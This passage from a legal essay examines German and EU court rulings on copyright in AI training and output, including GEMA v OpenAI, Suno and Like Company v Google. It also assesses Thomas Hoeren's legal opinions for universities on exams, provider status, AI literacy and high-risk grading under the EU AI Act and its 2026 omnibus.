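The other exception, § 60d, permits text and data mining for scientific research by non-commercial organisations, and rightholders cannot opt out of it. The judges applied it to LAION even though commercial developers also use its dataset. The consequences are limited because the dataset contains only links, so a company that wants to train on the pictures has to download them itself and needs its own exception.

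The court of appeal allowed a further appeal, and the Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026. According to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), the Federal Court will rule on 17 December. If the judges follow the reasoning from Hamburg, they can again leave open whether training itself is text and data mining.

### Song lyrics from ChatGPT

GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour in November 2025.

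Hoeren had considered this kind of copying in his opinion, where he contrasted programs that carry over blocks of text with ChatGPT, which calculates each next word by probability. He thought it very unlikely that a program like ChatGPT would reproduce whole passages of someone's work, but in a footnote he made an exception for very famous and often quoted texts. The songs in the Munich case, among them "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken", fall within that exception.

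His rule rests on a weak argument, because choosing words by probability is not the same as choosing them at random. A model trained on a song hundreds of times may assign a probability close to one to each next word and so reproduce the whole text. PwC's *LG München* reports that the court compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's answers and ruled out chance because the lyrics are long and complex. The court concluded that the model's parameters contained the songs and that this memorisation was itself copying.

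The court then held that § 44b covers the copies a developer makes to assemble training data, but not the copies memorised in the model, because memorised copies do more than prepare an analysis. Hoeren did not ask whether a model can be a copy, but his point about deletion leads to a similar result. Even if OpenAI deleted its collection of lyrics after training, the songs would remain in the model.

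The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges considered the law so clear that they did not refer the case to the Court of Justice. That decision was bold, given how long jurists had been arguing about the law. Förster (2026) reports some agreement among legal scholars and a pending appeal. The blog TechnoLlama found parts of the reasoning helpful and others unconvincing.

The same court went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards part of the recording and still contains the song. They objected that Suno had obtained its songs from YouTube by circumventing download restrictions. § 44b requires lawful access, so a developer who does this can lose the exception whether or not the model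 memorises the songs. Because part of the training took place in the United States, the judges also examined American fair use at length and rejected Suno's defence. Hoeren had expected American judges to guide European ones, but in this case a German court applied American law itself.

### Who is liable for the answer?

The Munich judges held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers because the company controls the model and simple prompts had been enough to produce them. A user who deliberately provokes such an answer may be responsible instead. Hoeren was advising universities, so he looked at what happens when a lecturer or student publishes the answer.

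Under § 97(1) of the Copyright Act, the rightholder can demand that the user take the text down and not publish it again. This claim does not depend on fault, so good faith is no defence. Damages require at least negligence. Hoeren asks whether users can be blamed for adopting the text blindly, but notes that they have no access to the training data and that the program does not name its sources. There is no infringement if the user has changed the text so much that nobody can recognise the original.

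In *Urheberrechtliche Zulässigkeit der Nutzung des Outputs einer Künstlichen Intelligenz*, Finke (2024) takes the stricter view that other people's rights in the output apply even if the protected passage appeared by chance and was never in the training data. If he is right, users can rely on Hoeren's explanation of how ChatGPT works to judge how likely an infringement is, but not as a defence when one occurs.

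Neither the opinion nor the Munich ruling settles how carefully a user must check. German courts expect a great deal of care from people who use someone else's work. Beckmann (2026) reports a Frankfurt judgment against a TikTok user who had put music into a commercial video although TikTok's terms allowed only non-commercial use. The court called this negligent because anyone who wants to use another person's work must make sure they are allowed to. It still awarded no damages because the claimant had not proved what licences for such uses normally cost.

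Unlike the TikTok user, who knew that the music was someone else's, a lecturer who publishes three paragraphs from ChatGPT may not know that one of them comes from a textbook. A court might expect her to spend a minute searching for a few of the sentences online. She could not claim ignorance if she had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of a hit song.

### The first case in Luxembourg

The Court of Justice of the EU has not yet decided its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25). A Hungarian publisher complains that Google used its articles to train the Gemini models and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced them in its answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, delivered his opinion in November 2026. The opinion does not bind the judges, as EconoTimes' *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026) notes.

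In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advises the Court not to answer the question about training, because nothing indicates that Google trained its models on these articles. He discusses it anyway, but warns that some of his views on it are provisional. He treats training as copying, as Hoeren did, and leans towards applying the text and data mining exception. Such an exception must not conflict with the normal exploitation of works or unreasonably harm rightholders, and he finds that this one does neither. If the Court eventually agrees, most training in the EU would be lawful unless rightholders have opted out, and the Munich court would have to reconsider at least part of its reasoning on § 44b.

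Szpunar is less favourable to Google on the chatbot's answers. Gemini can retrieve news articles from the web while answering and base its text on them. According to the CJEU's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thinks this can infringe press publishers' special right in certain circumstances. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar assumes that publishers can bargain with Google, which no competition authority has found.

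Retrieval also undermines Hoeren's contrast between programs that carry over text and programs that calculate it. In 2023 he correctly noted that ChatGPT relied on data collected earlier and did not search the web. A chatbot that retrieves an article still calculates each word, but it can follow the article closely even if the article is obscure, so his exception for famous texts is too narrow for such systems.

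### Exams and the universities

Universities had asked Hoeren mainly about exams. He treats cheating and copyright as separate questions, since a student can own the copyright in a text and still have deceived the examiner. Students usually declare that they wrote their work independently and named all their aids. A student violates this declaration by copying the substance of an answer from ChatGPT without disclosing it or having significantly steered the output. Hoeren accepts the use of ChatGPT for first ideas and suggestions for wording. He leaves the hard case, a prompt so detailed that the student must already know the material, to the exam regulations and the examiner.

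Hoeren finds the usual definition of research misconduct harder to apply. It covers invented data and the theft of other people's intellectual property, but a text by ChatGPT normally belongs to nobody else. He therefore relies on the rule's purpose, which is to let readers know which thoughts are the author's own.

Examiners may use AI only as an aid, because exam regulations require them to assess the work themselves. They can use it to get a second impression or to phrase their comments, but they may not adopt its assessment. The EU AI Act has since classified grading as a high-risk use. Hoeren also warns examiners not to paste papers into ChatGPT. Students usually have copyright in their papers, and OpenAI stated at the time that it used such inputs for training, so the exception for temporary copies in § 44a would not apply. As he read the regulations, examiners have no duty to disclose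 permitted help, though students who must declare their own use of ChatGPT are unlikely to find this fair.

Hoeren advises against banning AI completely, partly because ordinary programs such as the translator DeepL contain it. He recommends that each subject adapt its exam regulations and declarations. The state's Higher Education Act can stay as it is, because parliament would react too slowly and a uniform rule might conflict with academic freedom.

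KI:edu.nrw, the project behind the opinion, later published an English version. Its *Good to know* calls the text the first detailed legal assessment of the topic. In teaching slides from May 2023, Braungardt (2023) cites Hoeren for the point that developers interfere with copyright when they copy and store training data. The slides come from the same centre in Bochum that coordinated the opinion, so they are weak evidence of influence elsewhere. In May 2026 the German research network, DFN (2026), told universities in its legal newsletter that new rulings had made it unclear whether developers may train AI on copyrighted works.

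## How Hoeren reads the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and regulates AI mainly by the risk of its uses. Article 5 bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of subliminal manipulation. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers have strict duties. Annex III lists many of the high-risk uses, including grading, so the same language model can be harmless as a writing aid but high-risk when used to grade exams. Article 50 requires transparency about chatbots and about systems that generate text, images or sound. Few duties apply to most other AI systems, but general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT, have their own rules.

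In *Rechtsgutachten zur Bedeutung der europäischen KI-Verordnung für Hochschulen*, Hoeren (2025) answers 27 questions about the Act in 35 pages. KI:edu.nrw, the project behind his 2023 opinion, collected the questions from universities and discussed the list with experts. Hoeren argues from the wording of the Act, its recitals (the explanatory preamble) and German commentaries, and cites no judgments.

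Hoeren answers the questions separately, but one hypothetical case can raise most of them. A university downloads an open language model, adds a chat window, fine-tunes the model on its course materials and offers the result to its students. A year later, its examiners start using it to grade essays.

### When research stops being research

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Hoeren reads this exemption narrowly because its wording refers to the intended purpose, not the present use. In his view, if university researchers already plan a practical use, or merely think one possible, the exemption doesn't apply even in the first years of the project. In his ITM announcement, *New legal opinion on AI law and universities published*, he answers "mostly yes" to the question of whether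 the Act applies to universities.

Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Hoeren considers this self-evident, since the Act's duties begin only at that point. The exemption ends once a university uses its own system for the intended purpose, because that counts as putting it into service, and it never covers tests under real conditions. If the university also plans a use outside research, neither exemption helps. Hoeren therefore advises universities to keep records during development, because a high-risk system needs technical documentation before anyone puts it into service.

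The university in the example intended its chatbot for students from the beginning, so it can rely only on Article 2(8), and only until the launch. Article 2(8) would probably no longer cover a trial run in a real seminar.

Hoeren is right about planned uses but too strict about possible ones, because a purpose is what the developer intends, and almost any research software might one day be useful to somebody. Recital 25 also requires the Act to respect the freedom of science.

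Hoeren does not ask whether the research exemption also covers teaching, which the German constitution protects alongside research. The wording suggests that it does not, since a tool for both research and teaching has no sole purpose. Annex III also suggests this, because it covers educational institutions at all levels, and its entries on education would mean little for universities if their teaching were exempt.

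### From model to system

Under the Act, the provider of an AI system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, while a deployer uses a system under their own authority. ORCA.nrw's *Die KI Verordnung* (2024) had already pointed out that the Act can apply to universities in either role. If an outside funder pays for the development, Hoeren identifies the provider by the name under which the system appears. The funder is the provider if it publishes the system as its own, even though the university did the work.

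It is harder to tell when a university has developed a system. The Act does not define an AI model as such. Hoeren takes it to be the bare algorithm, which is not usable for practical tasks on its own. It becomes an AI system once someone adds enough components, such as a user interface, and recital 97 supports this reading. A university that adds the parts that make a model usable is therefore the provider of the resulting system. If it only passes on access to a system that already works, it is normally just the deployer. The university in the example started with a bare model, so it becomes a provider when it launches the chat window.

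Many universities connect their own chat page to OpenAI's models through a programming interface, and the first question on provider status concerns this arrangement. A programmer can work with the interface directly, which suggests that OpenAI already supplies a system, but an ordinary lecturer can't use it until the university adds the chat page, which suggests a model. The summary of Hoeren's opinion uses everyday users as the test, while his full answer requires only that practical use be possible. He leaves the result to the technical details of each case, so the universities that asked still don't know whether OpenAI supplies them with a system or a model.

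For Hoeren, the university's role under the Act does not depend on whether it runs the software on its own servers or on someone else's, and a contract with OpenAI cannot transfer that role. Giving the system a name such as "GPT@RUB" or "RWTHgpt" does not change the role either. Article 25(1)(a) treats anyone who puts their name on an existing system as its provider, but it mentions only high-risk systems. The commentary by Martini and Wendehorst regards this limit as a drafting error, but Hoeren sees no sign that it is one.

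Article 25(1)(b), on substantial modifications, has the same limit, but here Hoeren applies its basic idea to ordinary systems and to models too. He argues that someone who changes a system enough has developed a new one and so meets the general definition of a provider. He asks whether the change creates risks that the original provider's duties no longer cover. For a general-purpose model, he checks whether the technical documentation or the published summary of the training data needs an update. If either does, the university is the provider of a new model, but its duties extend only to its own change.

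This threshold is too low. Fine-tuning adds training data, so the summary would nearly always need an update, and a university could become a model provider by training on a few hundred lecture scripts. The European Commission proposed a much higher threshold in its guidelines of July 2025, under which someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Hoeren does not mention these guidelines, which appeared only weeks before his opinion. They do not bind the courts, but under them hardly any university would become a model provider through fine-tuning.

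This matters little for the university in the example, because the chat window already makes it the provider of a system. It has to make sure that users know they are talking to an AI and that software can recognise the chatbot's output as artificial.

### Who has to understand the tool?

The original version of Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure, to the best of their ability, that their staff and other people using AI systems "on their behalf" had sufficient AI literacy.

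According to Hoeren, all employees to whom the university has given an AI tool for their work need a basic understanding of how it works, even if nobody has told them to use it. External lecturers need this too, because they work in the university's interest. They must understand the tool well enough to judge how far to trust its answers. For a chatbot, this includes knowing that it can make things up.

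The university can largely decide what form the training takes. A short course can be enough, and an outside provider may teach it. The university does not have to test what people already know or issue certificates, but it should document what it has done. Pointing to a voluntary course is not enough, because the Act requires the university to *ensure* AI literacy. If necessary, the university must order its employees to attend.

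The wording does not clearly cover students. The German text covers people who use AI *im Auftrag* of the university, which suggests that the university has asked them to use it. The English "on their behalf" can also mean "in their interest", and both versions are equally authentic. If a lecturer requires students to use a chatbot for an assignment, they are covered even on the narrow reading. If the university merely gives them access, only the broad reading could include them, on the ground that studying is part of a university's purpose.

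Hoeren rejects the broad reading because the university, unlike an employer whose staff work with AI, gains nothing from the students' use. He also argues that a training duty might discourage universities from offering access, depriving students of a chance to learn how to use AI. The University of Oldenburg's *AI competence obligation for universities according to Art. 4* also limits the duty to mandatory use, and adds that the Act provides no fines for breaches of Article 4.

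The result is sensible, but the first reason is weak. The university gains just as little when it requires students to use a chatbot for an assignment, yet Hoeren includes students in that case. He also considers the university the deployer of a chatbot that students use, because it can grant or withdraw their access. But a deployer is by definition someone who *uses* a system. If the students' use counts as the university's use, it is odd to deny that they act on its behalf. Hoeren could reply that controlling access differs from assigning a task, but he does not address the conflict.

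He also considers whether universities must train people who are merely affected by AI decisions. The Act's definition of AI literacy mentions them, and Martini and Wendehorst's commentary seems to include them. Hoeren points out that Article 4 itself does not include them, and leaves their education to society as a whole.

### Grading and the human examiner

When examiners begin to grade essays with the chatbot, the university may also become a provider. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk is the provider of that high-risk system. Hoeren does not think a single prompt is enough, since one curious lecturer could then make the university a provider permanently. His test is whether employees use the system for the high-risk purpose repeatedly and systematically. The university is responsible for them because it can give them instructions.

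The institution has much less control over students and could hardly monitor their chats without violating data protection law. Hoeren therefore concludes that it may exclude high-risk uses by students in its terms of use. But the students must learn of the exclusion, so a clause in the small print is not enough.

Annex III covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer the learning process. Hoeren's examples of steering are placement tests that assign students to courses and software that decides which credits count after a change of university. He excludes self-study programs, feedback that only the student sees, and chatbots that help people choose a degree. In these cases, no institution uses the system's decision about the student.

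Some educational software is not AI under the Act. Following the Commission's guidelines, Hoeren excludes systems that rely on basic statistics, such as one that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. A dashboard that averages quiz results would be similar. He includes systems that independently apply abstract knowledge to many different cases. A program trained on earlier students' records to predict who will drop out would probably qualify.

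Article 6(3) is the decisive provision for grading. It takes a listed system out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task for an assessment. Hoeren applies this exemption to AI that suggests grades, provided the examiner questions the suggestion critically and makes the final decision. If the AI awards the grade and no human assesses the work afterwards, the system is high-risk.

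The summary of his opinion uses a different test, under which grading and steering are high-risk unless the consequences are minor. The two tests can lead to opposite results. A suggested grade for a final thesis has serious consequences even if a professor confirms it, while an automatic mark for a practice quiz has almost none.

The exception for suggested grades is the weakest part of the opinion. Under recital 53, a preparatory task has very little influence on the assessment that follows, and examples include file handling and translation. A suggested grade is already a draft of the assessment. The exempt grading software mentioned in the recital checks whether a teacher has departed from their usual pattern after the teacher has graded, whereas a suggested grade comes first and may influence the examiner. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is also always high-risk if it profiles people.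 Software that evaluates a student's performance arguably does so, and Hoeren does not discuss this.

The exception also fits badly with the rest of the Act. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, a duty that Philipp Schöbel discusses for universities in DFN's *Infobrief Recht 9 / 2026* (2026). If a human making the final decision were enough to take a grading system out of the high-risk class, this duty would have little left to apply to. The problem is worse if exam law allows examiners to use AI only as an aid, as Hoeren argued in his 2023 opinion, because the lawful uses in grading would then hardly ever be high-risk.

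His test also depends on how critically each examiner thinks, which a provider cannot know in advance. Article 22 of the GDPR has the same problem.

The university in the example would do better to treat its grading tool as high-risk. Its duties as provider would then include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity (Schöbel 2025, *KI-VO und Compliance-Anforderungen für Hochschulen*).

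Hoeren concludes that the exemption for open-source systems in Article 2(12) has little practical effect. It does not cover high-risk systems or those that fall under Article 5 or 50, and it does not apply to general-purpose models at all. Article 53(2) frees the developers of open models from some documentation duties, so the university may receive less information than it would from a commercial supplier.

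Hoeren finds one case in which the exemption matters. If a university puts a finished open-source system to a high-risk use, the original developer does not have to help the university meet its new duties. This cannot be true of chatbots, because they fall under Article 50, which puts them outside the exemption. For simpler open-source tools, the exemption would also remove the duty to train staff, an effect Hoeren overlooks.

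### Interpretation and judgement

Hoeren interprets the Act in this opinion and rarely judges it. His own preferences are clearest when he calls a burden on universities unreasonable. He makes this argument against requiring them to train every student who has access to a chatbot, and against holding them responsible for what individual students do with it. The Act's wording is open enough to allow his reading in both cases. He also reads the Act in ways that burden universities, interpreting the research exemption narrowly and treating staff training as compulsory.

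In 2022, Hoeren and Pinelli called clear legal requirements for AI a myth. The Act is far more detailed than the law they had in mind, but Hoeren leaves open a question about programming interfaces, which suggests that they are still partly right.

### The omnibus of 2026

The EU amended the Act before the high-risk duties had taken effect. The Council approved the changes, known as the digital omnibus on AI, on 29 June 2026, according to vbw's guide for Bavarian businesses, *Die KI-Verordnung nach dem KI-Omnibus* (2026). Under the original timetable, the Act as a whole would have applied from August 2026 (Schöbel, *Die KI-VO im Omnibus*, 2026). The omnibus postpones the duties for high-risk systems. The Commission's proposal gave 2 December 2027 as the latest date for these duties to start applying to the uses in Annex III, which include grading. The university in the example therefore has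 more time to prepare its documentation, but the duties will still apply to it.

Article 4 has become weaker. SZA's *KI-Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, reports lower requirements for AI literacy, and Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Kompetenz nach dem Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the new rule as a duty to promote literacy without guaranteeing it. Hoeren based his argument for compulsory courses on the word "ensure", so the change undermines it. A university that only has to promote literacy can much more easily justify voluntary training. It may still want to make the training compulsory for examiners who use AI, since people who oversee a high-risk system must still have the necessary competence.

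The omnibus also adds bans concerning intimate content and child sexual abuse material. Hochschulforum Digitalisierung's *Aktualisiertes Rechtsgutachten zur europäischen KI-Verordnung für Hochschulen* explains that universities also have to guard against such misuse of the AI applications they provide. Hoeren had considered clear terms of use sufficient to deal with high-risk uses by students. For the banned content, a university that offers an image generator would be unwise to rely on terms of use alone, because it can also block requests for such content technically.

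Hoeren revised the opinion himself in September 2026, this time for KI:Expertisezentrum.nrw, a centre that the universities of North Rhine-Westphalia run jointly. He updated his analysis to account for the omnibus and kept his view that the research exemption rarely applies.
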